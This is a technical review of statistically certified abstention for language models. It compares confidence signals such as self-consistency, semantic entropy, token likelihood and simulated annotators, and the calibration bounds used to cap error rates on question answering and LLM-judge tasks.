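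The ordering gap measures the best any rule could do with the score, which is to answer where the chance of error given the score is lowest. A plain threshold does worse if the highest scores are not the safest. This happens when a signal gives its top values to a few repeated misconceptions, which the scan then reaches first.

### Order, ties and the limits of AUROC

Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring a positive score or taking its logarithm doesn't change which questions the system answers, as long as the threshold is transformed the same way. The same is true of recalibrating a model's stated confidence so that "90%" means right nine times in ten, though this does make the figure more accurate for readers.

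In practice there are two exceptions. The first is a fixed grid of thresholds. Kotte's has 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, so a score whose values mostly fall between 0.99 and 1 gets only two or three useful thresholds, and stretching that range would give the scan more thresholds at which to stop. Dong and Shinnou suggest placing the grid at quantiles of the scores in a separate pilot sample, which removes the dependence on scale. The second is a recalibration method, such as isotonic regression, that rounds scores into steps and so creates new ties.

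A score with a higher AUROC can have lower coverage, as with scores A and B earlier. Two scores can also have the same AUROC but very different coverage. With 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong as before, scores C and D below both have an AUROC of 0.80. Score C puts 42 right answers at the top and orders the other 58 at random. Score D puts 18 wrong answers at the bottom and orders the other 82 at random.

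| Coverage, without a safety margin | Score C | Score D |
|---|---|---|
| Target 10% | 52% | 0% |
| Target 15% | 59% | 82% |

Score D is good at spotting hopeless answers, but after these are removed, 12 of the remaining 82 answers (14.6%) are still wrong, and D can't be used to lower that rate further. It can therefore meet a 15% error target, where it allows far more answers than C, but not a 10% target.

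A large tie at the top of the ranking can leave a system with no usable threshold. When the error rate must be certified, this can happen even if the tied answers meet the target. Suppose a model's samples all agree on 450 of 1,000 calibration questions, and 36 of those 450 answers are wrong. The observed error rate is 8%, below the 10% target, but the Clopper–Pearson upper bound at δ = 0.05 is about 10.4%. The strictest available threshold therefore fails, the scan stops, and the system answers nothing.

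Now suppose a second signal, such as token likelihood, breaks the tie by putting 300 of these answers ahead of the other 150, and that only 12 of the 300 are wrong. The bound for the 300 is about 6.4% and the threshold passes. Adding the other 150 brings back the failing group of 450, so the scan stops there with a coverage of 30%. (A Hoeffding bound would give 11.1% for the 300 and certify nothing, so the choice of bound can undo the gain from a better score.)

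The tie-break has to help separate correct answers from wrong ones. Picking 300 of the 450 at random would leave the error rate at about 8% and widen the margin, because there would be fewer answers. The designer must also fix the tie-break before seeing the calibration labels, like any other part of the score. In this case, more data could also solve the problem without a tie-break, since 650 unanimous answers with 52 wrong have the same 8% error rate and just pass. If the unanimous answers had a true error rate of 12%, no amount of calibration data would help.

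### When the model already meets the target

All of this assumes that the base error rate μ is above the target α. If μ is below α, the floor is zero and a system can answer every question, so no score can increase coverage. But μ has to be far enough below α to certify. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 10% target, the Clopper–Pearson test at full coverage passes with up to 84 errors, so a model with a base error rate of 9.5% will usually fail and still need a score.

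Even when μ is 5%, a scan that starts at the strict end can fail if the score is uninformative. Suppose the first threshold accepts 61 answers and the test allows at most two of them to be wrong. With a random score, 5% of those answers are wrong on average, and the test passes only about 41% of the time, although the same model would almost always pass at full coverage.

The designer can avoid this by testing full coverage first, since any order fixed in advance is valid, but a failure at that first step ends the scan with nothing certified. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version that splits δ among several starting points. For example, half of δ could go to a single test at full coverage and the other half to the usual scan from the strictest threshold down. If the full-coverage test passes, the system answers everything and needs no confidence score.

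## Certified comparisons on short answers and data extraction

To compare confidence signals, an experiment should change only the signal and keep the model, questions, error target and statistical bound fixed. Three studies come close to this, using tasks that a program can grade, such as trivia, multiple-choice questions, scheduling puzzles and extracting names from text. Their results differ on which signal is best, and much of the difference comes from ties among the most confident answers.

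### Six scores on eight datasets

Kotte ran the widest comparison, with six open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters: four from the Qwen2.5 family, Gemma-3 4B and Ministral 8B. In three of the eight datasets, the model picks out named entities, such as people and places, from news, Wikipedia or social media. In two it answers factual questions (TriviaQA and Natural Questions), in two it answers multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and in the last it extracts the fields of a document as JSON. Each model gave a greedy answer and ten samples at temperature 0.7, except the 72B model, which gave only the greedy answer. Kotte calibrated on 60% of each dataset, tested on the rest, set δ to 0.1 and tried target error rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%.

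Two of the scores, the length-averaged likelihood and the token margin, come from token probabilities. The token margin is the gap between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the whole output. Self-consistency is the share of the ten samples that match the greedy answer, and semantic entropy uses the same samples. For names and JSON, Kotte adds a score for agreement on the individual entities or fields, taking the lowest value across the samples. The table shows each score's AUROC, averaged over models, next to the average loss when the models answer everything.

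| Dataset | Average loss | Token margin | Likelihood | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy | Entity or field agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, news | 36% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Names, Wikipedia | 54% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Names, social media | 48% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA | 44% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.52 | – |
| Natural Questions | 80% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 | – |
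| MMLU, science | 52% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.52 | – |
| MMLU, humanities | 33% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.48 | – |
| JSON | 3% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Self-consistency ranks first on seven of the eight datasets, usually by a wide margin, but drawing its ten samples took three to five times as long as generating the greedy answers. The two token scores never differ by more than 0.03, and on names and exam questions they are barely better than chance.

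The exception, token margin's win on JSON, is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends mostly on two closely related Qwen models, tested on documents that Kotte describes as template-based. Kotte reports an average loss on JSON of 6% for the 3B model and 11% for the 7B model. These two losses account for almost all of the 3% average over the five models that gave samples, so the other three must have made almost no mistakes.

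The table's ranking uses AUROC, which does not measure coverage, and Kotte's certified results hardly test that ranking. Outside JSON, none of the three main bounds certified any of the 157 combinations of model, dataset and score at targets of 5% and 10%, and each bound certified four at 20%. Nearly all the certificates at strict targets come from JSON, where most of the models already met the target without using a score.

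Kotte reports certified counts by task and bound rather than by score, so only a few cases show what a particular score achieved. The most informative is the 3B Qwen model on TriviaQA with a 30% target error rate. With self-consistency, the chosen threshold accepted 222 calibration answers, about 37% of the total, with an observed error rate of 21.6%. The Hoeffding bound was 29.8%, just under the target. Because this model gets 55% of the questions wrong, the abstention floor limits coverage to about 64%. The other certificates on harder tasks for which Kotte names the score also use self-consistency, except for one by the 72B model, which had no samples to compare.

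Kotte's baseline without a safety margin allows a rough comparison of the scores' coverage. Kotte tuned thresholds on the calibration data at a 10% target and averaged the results over five models and eight datasets. Self-consistency answered 15.4% of questions, an entropy threshold 13.2% and token margin 13.1%. If the models answered nearly all of JSON, one of the eight datasets, average coverage on the other seven was about 3% with self-consistency and below 1% with the other two. Self-consistency's large lead in AUROC therefore gave it only a very small lead in coverage, because the models were too inaccurate for the target.

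(Another of Kotte's tables looks far more generous. At a 20% target on TriviaQA, it shows the best score letting the 14B Qwen model answer 73% of test questions and the 7B model 51%. It doesn't name the scores, and its figures come from an "original run" that seems to predate the corrected scan. With the corrected scan, each bound certified only one of the 40 question-answering combinations at that target. The older code searched the whole grid of thresholds without stopping at the first failure, which voids the guarantee. It also differed in its grid and its bets, so it isn't clear how much of the lost coverage was real.)

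### Why semantic entropy looked useless

In this experiment, semantic entropy scores 0.52 on TriviaQA and self-consistency scores 0.82, although both summarize the same ten samples. Kotte says the semantic entropy result reflects a shortcut in his code and not semantic entropy itself. The code groups two answers only if their strings match exactly, without testing whether they mean the same thing.

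Coarse grouping must be part of the explanation, but it can't produce a gap this large on its own. If both scores used the same groups, they would give the highest confidence to almost the same answers, the ones on which all ten samples agree. Suppose that 60% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones are unanimous. If entropy ordered the remaining answers at random, its AUROC would still be 0.725. Even if it ordered them as badly as possible, its AUROC would be 0.555. Self-consistency could reach 0.82 on the same data by ordering the remaining answers fairly well.

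So the two scores probably compared different strings. For example, self-consistency may have matched the short final answers while the entropy code grouped the full responses. Small differences in wording would then put almost every sample in its own group, giving nearly every question the same, maximal entropy. Two other rows of the table fit this explanation. On MMLU, semantic entropy still scores about 0.5, even though the answer is a single letter and exact matching is adequate. On JSON, where the format fixes the wording, it scores 0.68, close to self-consistency's 0.73. In any case, these numbers are not evidence against semantic entropy with a proper test of meaning.

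### Agreement against likelihood on long and short answers

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues reported coverage directly in 2024, for an early Gemini Pro model. They certified the answered-and-wrong rate, so their figures can't be compared with certificates for selective risk. For each question, they generated the greedy answer and ten samples at temperature 0.9, then computed three scores. The *match count* is the number of samples that the model judges to match the greedy answer. The *expected match count* is a finer version that averages over the model's probabilities. The baseline is the summed log-likelihood of the greedy answer.

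The Temporal Sequences dataset has 4,000 scheduling puzzles. A typical puzzle lists where witnesses saw Jennifer during the day and asks when she could have gone to the library. The right answer is "1pm to 4pm", but the model often writes a paragraph of reasoning around it. With 3,200 calibration questions and a 5% target, conformal risk control let the system answer 67% of test questions using the expected match count, 60% using the match count and 39% using likelihood. At a 10% target, the figures were 88%, 89% and 78%.

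The probabilities in a paragraph of explanation may mostly reflect the model's choice of words, which averaging doesn't remove. This is a more likely explanation than length, because dividing by length did no better than the plain version in any experiment.

One reason to discount the gap on this dataset is that the same model and the same kind of similarity prompt produced both the match count and the right-or-wrong labels for these long answers, so the two may share mistakes.

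All three systems met the 5% target, but their selective risk, the error rate among the questions they answered, was about 5% with the expected match count, 3% with the match count and 10% with likelihood. The system using likelihood also answered the fewest questions.

On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the order changed. With 800 calibration questions and a 10% target, likelihood allowed the system to answer 46% of test questions and the expected match count 35%. The match count allowed none. (At a 20% target, the authors found likelihood somewhat worse than the agreement scores.)

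The match count's coverage is zero because too many questions tie at the highest count. Each experiment was repeated with ten random draws of the calibration set. At several of the smaller calibration sizes, the average abstention rate was 91.9%, and an average of 1.2% of questions were answered wrongly. These averages are consistent with nine draws in which no questions were answered and one in which about 81% were answered, with 12% of all questions answered wrongly. If so, the greedy answer matched all ten samples on roughly four in five questions, and about 15% of those unanimous answers were wrong. No threshold is stricter than unanimity, so the match count can't meet a 10% target with any amount of calibration data. The expected match count breaks such ties, which raised coverage from zero to 35%.

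The likelihood result seems to contradict Kotte's table, where likelihood trails self-consistency on TriviaQA by more than 0.2 in AUROC. The models differ, and Kotte averages the log-likelihood over tokens while Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues sum it. Both results could still hold for a single model. Self-consistency gives all unanimous answers the same score, so even with a high AUROC it can't meet an error target below their error rate. Likelihood may rank answers less well overall but still pick out a small group with a lower error rate.

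The TriviaQA comparison uses a single test set of 200 questions, so the 11-point gap between likelihood and the expected match count amounts to about 22 questions. The paper's error bars show variation between calibration draws but not variation from the choice of test questions.

(The study also reports high-probability certificates with δ = 0.05, but those figures can't be right. With ten calibration questions and a 10% target, one of the bounds let the system answer 99.6% of the puzzles, and the answered-and-wrong rate was 12.3%. No valid bound can pass on ten questions at that δ, since a system with a true rate of 10% gets through ten questions without an error 35% of the time. The results for conformal risk control behave as the theory says they should. At a 5% target, for instance, the system abstains on everything with 10 or 15 calibration questions and starts to answer at 20.)

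### Similarity graphs under COIN

In their COIN experiments, Wang and colleagues certified selective risk with δ = 0.05 and compared semantic entropy with the three graph scores (degree, eccentricity and eigenvalue). Their standard score for multiple-choice questions is *predictive entropy*, the entropy of the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. They tested five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 10,956 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and 2,000 questions from TriviaQA. They split the questions evenly between calibration and test, repeated the split 100 times, and reported power. On TriviaQA, they counted an answer as correct if an embedding model rated its similarity to the reference answer above 0.7.

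The eigenvalue score had the best power overall across error targets. The comparison appears only as curves, so its lead over semantic entropy is hard to quantify. With LLaMA-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the eigenvalue score had a reported power of 0.56 at an 11% error target. Conformal Alignment, an older method that trains a predictor of correctness, had a power 0.21 lower using the same score, so this gap measures the difference between two calibration methods.

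The eigenvalue score probably leads because its graded similarities produce fewer ties than semantic entropy, which by default here uses only group sizes. Token probabilities, when available, can also break ties, and Wang and colleagues also ran semantic entropy with group probabilities taken from the model. With these probabilities, test error stayed below the target on average, but for some models it varied more across splits than in the version based on counts.

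Token probabilities did well on multiple-choice questions in Wang and colleagues' tests. With predictive entropy and Qwen2.5-14B, their system kept 85% of its correct answers on CommonsenseQA at a 15% target error rate. In Kotte's table, the token scores on MMLU are no better than chance. The datasets differ, but the two studies also use the probabilities differently. Wang and colleagues let the model write a single token and compare the probabilities of the options at that point. Kotte's two scores average over every output token, so if the model writes anything besides the letter, tokens unrelated to the choice dilute the signal.

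The COIN formula accepts a threshold only if every stricter threshold also passes. A finely graded score could never meet this requirement, because its strictest threshold accepts a single answer, and the upper bound on the error rate is then at least 95%. In practice, Wang and colleagues describe taking the loosest threshold that passes. This leaves a gap in the certificate, because the proof for fixed-sequence testing doesn't cover that rule, and the loosest of many tests is the one most likely to have passed by luck. Their average test error stayed below the target throughout, so the practical effect was probably small.

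### When a failed trial counts as zero

COIN's power figures also need care because Wang and colleagues enter a zero for any trial whose test error exceeds the target. The reported figure is therefore roughly the usual power multiplied by the share of trials that stayed within the target.

A trial can fail this check even when the certificate holds, because the test questions are a sample. Suppose the target is 10%, and a threshold with a true selective risk of 9% accepts 500 answers. The observed error rate will exceed 10% in about one trial in five. If the system keeps 60% of the correct answers, its reported power drops to about 0.48. A stricter threshold, with a true risk of 8%, accepts 460 answers and keeps 56% of the correct ones. It fails in about one trial in twenty, so its reported power is 0.53. The measure ranks the stricter threshold higher, although that threshold returns fewer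 correct answers in a typical trial.

This probably explains an odd result in the COIN experiments. On CommonsenseQA with Vicuna-13B and a 25% target, Wang and colleagues report a power of 0.92 with the Hoeffding bound and 0.79 with Clopper–Pearson. The Hoeffding bound is never tighter than Clopper–Pearson, so it can't keep more correct answers in any one trial. Its higher average power can only come from averaging in fewer zeros. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) later ran both bounds in *LEC* with the same model, dataset, target and δ, and got the expected order, with 0.79 for Clopper–Pearson and 0.76 for Hoeffding.

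The two papers share a first author and a method, but their numbers don't always match. For Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA at a 15% target, COIN with the Clopper–Pearson bound has a power of 0.85 in the first paper and 0.97 in the second. A power of zero in about 12 of the 100 trials would explain the difference, though prompts or other details may also have changed.

The rule tends to favor signals whose true error rate is further below the target. This is often the case for a coarse score, because its thresholds are far apart and the scan has to stop well short of the limit. The eigenvalue score's lead is a little more convincing because it came despite this tendency.

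### Fewer samples

Each sample requires a model call, so the number a certificate needs matters. Wang and colleagues varied this number with LLaMA-3.1-8B. On TriviaQA, cutting the samples used for semantic entropy from ten to five did not change power at any target they tried. On CommonsenseQA, they reduced the samples from 20 to 10. Power showed no significant loss down to 14 samples at a 15% target, and it stayed stable down to 10 at looser targets. Test error remained under control in every case, as expected, since the number of samples is only part of the score's design.

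This is surprising because five samples give much less detail than ten. Five samples can produce only seven patterns of group sizes, compared with 42 for ten. With five samples, a larger number of doubtful answers also tie for the top rank by being unanimous. An answer that the model gives 80% of the time has a 33% chance of appearing in all five samples, compared with an 11% chance of appearing in all ten.

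This is probably because the targets were loose enough for the unanimous answers to pass without the extra detail. On TriviaQA, by contrast, about 15% of Gemini Pro's unanimous answers were wrong, and a 10% target was out of reach with ten samples. Using only five would have added less reliable answers to that group. A designer can easily check the error rate among unanimous answers on separate labelled questions. If it is well below the target, five samples may be enough. If it is above the target, more samples will help only if some of the wrong answers change between samples, and a score that breaks ties is the better choice.

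### One signal across seven models

The main results in *LEC* keep the signal fixed and vary the calibration, which helps to show how large the differences between signals would have to be to matter. The signal is predictive entropy on CommonsenseQA. LEC accepts the loosest threshold at which

(k + 1) / n ≤ α

where n is the number of accepted calibration answers and k the number of wrong ones. Wang and colleagues state that the error rate among answered questions then stays below α on average over calibration sets, with no failure probability to choose.

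That can't be true of every score. With a random score, a base error rate of 30% and a target of 10%, the ten top-ranked answers are all right in about 3% of calibration sets, and LEC finds a passing threshold. The system then releases answers that are wrong 30% of the time. On most other calibration sets it releases nothing, which doesn't lower the error rate among released answers, so that rate is 30% overall. Angelopoulos addresses the same difficulty with selective risk by adding a correction for unstable thresholds. With an informative score and more than 4,000 calibration questions, the excess over the target should be tiny, and in the experiments the average test error stayed below the target for all seven models.

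LEC usually gains a few points of power over COIN. At a 10% target, power rose from 0.37 to 0.41 for LLaMA-3.2-3B and from 0.87 to 0.88 for Qwen2.5-14B. The gain is larger when the certificate is based on few accepted answers, as with LLaMA-3.2-3B at a 5% target, where power rose from 0.12 to 0.20. Like LEC's gain, the extra coverage from Lin and Dong's asymptotic calibration comes from the calibration method, not the signal.

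The choice of model mattered far more. The table shows power for COIN with the Clopper–Pearson bound, and a dash means no threshold passed.

| Model | Target 5% | Target 10% | Target 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | – | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Vicuna-7B | – | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | – | 0.14 | 0.47 |
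| Qwen2.5-14B | – | 0.87 | 0.97 |

At a 15% error target, Qwen2.5-3B kept far more of its correct answers than LLaMA-3.2-3B. At 10%, Qwen2.5-3B could answer nothing, while LLaMA-3.2-3B still kept 37% of its correct answers. Qwen2.5-14B had no usable threshold at 5%, although it was the most accurate of the models for which the paper gives counts, with about 4,185 right answers on the test questions against 3,727 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to wrong answers with very low entropy. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether it is right or wrong, its most confident answers contain too many errors to meet a strict target, even if the confidence signal ranks answers better on average.

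Wang and colleagues also tried passing a question to a second model when the first was unsure. At a 15% error target, Qwen2.5-3B followed by LLaMA-3.1-8B gave 3,452 correct answers, compared with 3,338 for Qwen alone and 3,080 for LLaMA alone. At 5%, the pair returned exactly what LLaMA returned alone.

The results suggest that a signal can work well for one model and be unusable for another of the same generation. A designer who wants a strict error target should therefore check the errors among the particular model's most confident answers, since they can't be inferred from the model's accuracy or the signal's AUROC elsewhere.

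### Which figures can be compared

The figures allow few direct comparisons between signals, because the studies certify different error rates and some report power while others report coverage. COIN and LEC also use different similarity cut-offs for a correct answer on TriviaQA (0.7 and 0.6). None of these studies certifies an error rate for stated confidence, self-evaluation or a probe on the model's activations.

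In the table below, only the three rows from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compare signals with everything else held fixed. Figures in different rows are not directly comparable.

| Study | Model and task | Error target | Result by signal | What the figures can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | Gemini Pro, scheduling puzzles | 5% answered and wrong, on average | Coverage: expected match count 67%, match count 60%, likelihood 39% | Each other |
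| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | Gemini Pro, scheduling puzzles | 10% answered and wrong, on average | Coverage: expected match count 88%, match count 89%, likelihood 78% | Each other |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | Gemini Pro, TriviaQA | 10% answered and wrong, on average | Coverage: expected match count 35%, match count 0%, likelihood 46% | Each other, with only 200 test questions |
| Kotte | Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 30% selective risk, δ = 0.1 | Coverage of the calibration set: self-consistency 37% | No printed figure for another signal |
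| Wang and colleagues, COIN | LLaMA-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 11% selective risk, δ = 0.05 | Power, with zeros for failed trials: eigenvalue 0.56 | Conformal Alignment with the same signal, 0.35 |
| Wang and colleagues, LEC | LLaMA-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 10% selective risk, δ = 0.05 | Power with Clopper–Pearson: predictive entropy 0.60 | Other models and bounds with the same signal |

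## Certified comparisons for models that judge other models' answers

Developers often want to know which of two answers people would prefer. Asking people about every pair is slow and expensive, so many developers ask a language model instead. This *judge* reads a question and two candidate answers and names the better one. An error is a verdict that differs from the human choice, and the certificate bounds the error rate among the verdicts the system accepts. With a 15% error target, at least 85% of accepted verdicts must match the human choice.

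The task is simpler for confidence signals in one respect, because the verdict is a single letter, A or B. Answers don't have to be grouped by meaning, since the probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer. But people often disagree about which answer is better, and a good signal has to account for that as well as for the judge's own mistakes.

### Simulated annotators

The simplest signal is *label probability*, the probability that the judge gives to the letter it picks. Jung and colleagues found that it overstated agreement with people, and in 2024 they proposed *simulated annotators* as a replacement. They prompt the judge N times, each time showing it a few example pairs with one person's preferences, and average the label probabilities:

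score = max over y of (1/N) Σⱼ p(y | x, examples from annotator j)

Suppose five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30. The judge picks A, with a score of 0.72.

Jung and colleagues compared the signals on AlpacaEval (instructions to a chat assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of online posts). The table shows AUROC.

| Judge and dataset | Label probability | Stated confidence | Simulated annotators |
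|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, AlpacaEval | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4-turbo, TL;DR | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, AlpacaEval | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, TL;DR | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

It isn't clear that the method works by simulating people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the preferences in the examples with random labels, GPT-4-turbo still had an AUROC of 0.705 on AlpacaEval. About three quarters of the gain over label probability therefore didn't depend on real preferences, and may come from averaging over several prompts. On TL;DR, random labels gave almost no gain, so the real preferences mattered there.

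They also tried semantic entropy with Mistral-7B. The judge wrote 20 chains of reasoning for each pair, and an entailment model grouped them by meaning. The AUROC was 0.57 on AlpacaEval, against 0.63 for simulated annotators, and the two signals almost tied on TL;DR (0.650 and 0.654). Semantic entropy probably suits this task badly because it measures how much the arguments differ in meaning, even when they all favor the same answer.

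### Stated confidence and the order of the answers

Stated confidence is the weakest signal in five of the six rows above. Overconfidence alone can't explain a low AUROC.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, got even worse results with four open judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked for a number between 0 (a total guess) and 1 (absolute certainty). Across three preference datasets, this number's AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.50, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 for label probability. Part of the problem may be that they elicited the number separately from the verdict they graded, so the two may not always refer to the same choice. In a judging prompt, a model could also take a "score" to mean a grade for the answers. Even a judge that reports its own preference accurately may know little about how widely people share it.

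The stated-confidence results for Skywork-Critic, a judge fine-tuned only to pick a letter, probably reflect missing data. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on all three datasets, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was almost exactly the accuracy minus one half. Both would follow if the judge wrote no usable number and the code filled in 0.5 each time.

The evidence against stated confidence is also mixed. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with label probability, using two small judges on four datasets. The two signals' AUROCs were always within 0.02 of each other, but both were poor, mostly between 0.52 and 0.66. None of these studies reports certified coverage for stated confidence.

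Judges tend to favor an answer for its position in the prompt, which weakens label probability as a confidence signal. Badshah and colleagues correct for this by running the judge on both orders and averaging the probabilities. If an answer gets a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.25 when it comes second, the average is only 0.60. With Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, a set of chat conversations, averaging raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.78, but with Llama-3.1-70B the gain was only 0.003.

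The two-order score also beat simulated annotators in all six comparisons, with two model calls instead of five. But Badshah and colleagues counted the five simulated votes instead of averaging their probabilities, which leaves only three possible scores (0.6, 0.8 and 1). At a 10% error target on MT-Bench, simulated annotators scored this way covered 17% to 23% of pairs, depending on the judge, while the two-order score covered 25% to 54%. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of the signal, because the two-order score also used a looser certificate, which holds only on average over calibration sets.

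(Their test of self-consistency looks unreliable. With five sampled verdicts, the share of votes had an AUROC at or below chance in five of six cases, yet the majority vote raised accuracy by up to 10 points. Votes sampled from a two-letter distribution should mostly reproduce the more likely letter, so the sampled run probably differed in some other way.)

### What extra sampling buys

Jung and colleagues measured how coverage depends on the number of simulated annotators, using Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used a cascade of three judges. Mistral-7B judges every pair first, GPT-3.5-turbo judges the pairs on which Mistral abstains, and GPT-4-turbo judges the rest. Each judge has its own threshold, and the method divides the failure probability among them. The agreement target was 85%. A relative cost of 1 is the price of asking GPT-4-turbo once about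 every pair.

| Simulated annotators | Coverage | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.9% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 61.5% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 62.1% | 1.92 |
| 5 | 63.2% | 2.85 |

Increasing the number of annotators from one to five raised coverage by 2.3 points and more than quadrupled the cost. With one annotator, the score is just the label probability from a prompt with examples, so averaging across annotators adds very little coverage here.

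At an 80% target, with one annotator, a cascade of Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B and GPT-3.5-turbo covered 68.3% of pairs at a relative cost of 0.13. Replacing Mixtral with GPT-4-turbo, a stronger judge, raised coverage to 77.6% and relative cost to 0.22.

(The coverage figures may all be somewhat high. With five annotators, the average agreement on test pairs was 85.8%, barely above the target. There were 500 calibration pairs, and the cascade would have accepted about 316 of them. Given how many each judge accepted, the bounds as described would allow only about 26 disagreements, or 8%, so agreement on test pairs should have been nearer 90%. The experiments may have used a smaller safety margin than the theorem requires.)

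### A learned score with the same calibration

Jin and colleagues compared several signals in one cascade. Their own signal, a learned version of simulated annotators, feeds a small neural network the judge's label probabilities under every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples. Five annotators with five examples each give 5 × (2⁵ − 1) = 155 subsets, so scoring one pair takes up to 155 calls to each judge that sees it, compared with five for ordinary simulated annotators.

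For each dataset, the network was trained on about 3,000 additional labelled examples. Training penalizes the network unless a verdict that matches people's verdicts scores higher than one that doesn't by at least some margin. A wide margin separates the two groups more clearly but is harder to achieve on noisy data, so the procedure adjusts the margin during training. The "plain" version in the table leaves the margin out.

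The cascade consisted of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B. The agreement target was 85%, with δ = 0.1 and 500 calibration pairs. HH-RLHF is a set of preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Each cell gives coverage, then the *success rate*, which is the share of 1,000 random splits in which agreement on the test pairs reached 85%.

| Signal | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
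|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 37.6% (87%) | 56.2% (87%) | 43.8% (75%) | 58.6% (0%) |
| One random annotator | 33.2% (92%) | 49.5% (90%) | 41.5% (73%) | 34.2% (36%) |
| Simulated annotators | 34.1% (91%) | 51.8% (90%) | 45.8% (74%) | 31.0% (47%) |
| Learned, plain | 34.6% (93%) | 52.4% (91%) | 43.5% (75%) | 32.7% (38%) |
| Learned, with margin | 38.4% (95%) | 56.4% (93%) | 47.6% (79%) | 36.9% (52%) |

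The success rates on TL;DR and HH-RLHF are far too low for a valid certificate with δ = 0.1. Kotte proved that fixed-order threshold testing doesn't need the risk to rise steadily as the threshold falls, so scores without that trend, which Jin and colleagues blame, should not cause these failures. Chance variation in the test pairs could pull a success rate somewhat below 90%, but not to zero in 1,000 splits. Label probability was close to useless on HH-RLHF, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.55 for the judges Jin and colleagues list. A working certificate would therefore have made the system decline nearly every pair, but the system accepted 58.6% of them. Something in the calibration must have gone wrong, so coverage in those two columns is weak evidence of what the signals could achieve under a certificate.

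On AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where the success rates are about right, the learned score with a margin covered 4 to 5 points more than simulated annotators. It covered less than one point more than plain label probability, though label probability fell slightly short of the 90% success rate. That is a small gain for 3,000 labels and 155 calls. With a second cascade, which began with Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, no signal reached 90% success on any dataset.

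Low success rates also appear when the judge must pick the best of many answers. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B choose among ten summaries with an 81% agreement target. Coverage was 47% with the highest probability as the score, 52% with the margin over the runner-up and 54% with the agreement among simulated votes, but success rates were only 66% to 74%. They report that first narrowing the ten summaries to a shortlist of the judge's top choices raised coverage with the margin score from 52% to 63% and agreement from 83% to 87%.

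Those two gains are hard to reconcile. The shortlist keeps the judge's top two answers, which alone determine the margin, so the cases should keep the same scores and order. Accepting more of them can't reduce the number of errors, yet the reported errors fell from about 8.8% of all cases to 8.2%.

### Judges of factual answers

In another version of the task, the judge classifies a single answer to a factual question as true or false. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) count a verdict as right if it matches a label based on a reference answer. The judge first gives a verdict without searching the web. If its confidence is below a threshold, it searches, reads the top three results and gives a new verdict. If its confidence is then below a second threshold, it abstains.

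The table compares the coverage of three scores at two error targets with δ = 0.05, with Qwen3-8B judging its own answers. The first score is the entropy of the judge's probabilities for "True" and "False", which ranks verdicts in the same order as label probability. The second comes from a probe, a small network that takes the judge's last layer as input. The third comes from a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights fine-tuned to predict whether the verdict is right.

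| Dataset | Entropy, 10% | Probe, 10% | Fine-tuned, 10% | Entropy, 15% | Probe, 15% | Fine-tuned, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% | 14% | 70% | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Natural Questions | 2% | 7% | 28% | 24% | 42% | 64% |
| PopQA | 87% | 82% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 4% | 2% | 44% | 49% | 47% | 76% |

The fine-tuned score has or ties for the highest coverage in every column pair, and its lead is largest on the harder datasets. The probe is much less consistent. On TriviaQA at a 10% target, it covers 49 points less than entropy, which needs no training.

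These coverage figures are not certified, although the average test error always stayed below the target. The calibration searches up to about a million pairs of thresholds and applies the full δ to each. The probe and the fine-tuned score also learn from the calibration labels, so they aren't fixed in advance. Cross-validation keeps each question's own label out of its score, but the other labels still influence it.

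Badshah and colleagues also report a search for the entropy score with a Bonferroni correction over all the pairs. At a 10% target, the correction reduces coverage from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA and from 87% to zero on PopQA. With a million pairs, the smallest error-free set that can pass grows from 29 verdicts to 160. Testing the pairs in a fixed order would probably lose much less coverage, but they didn't try it.

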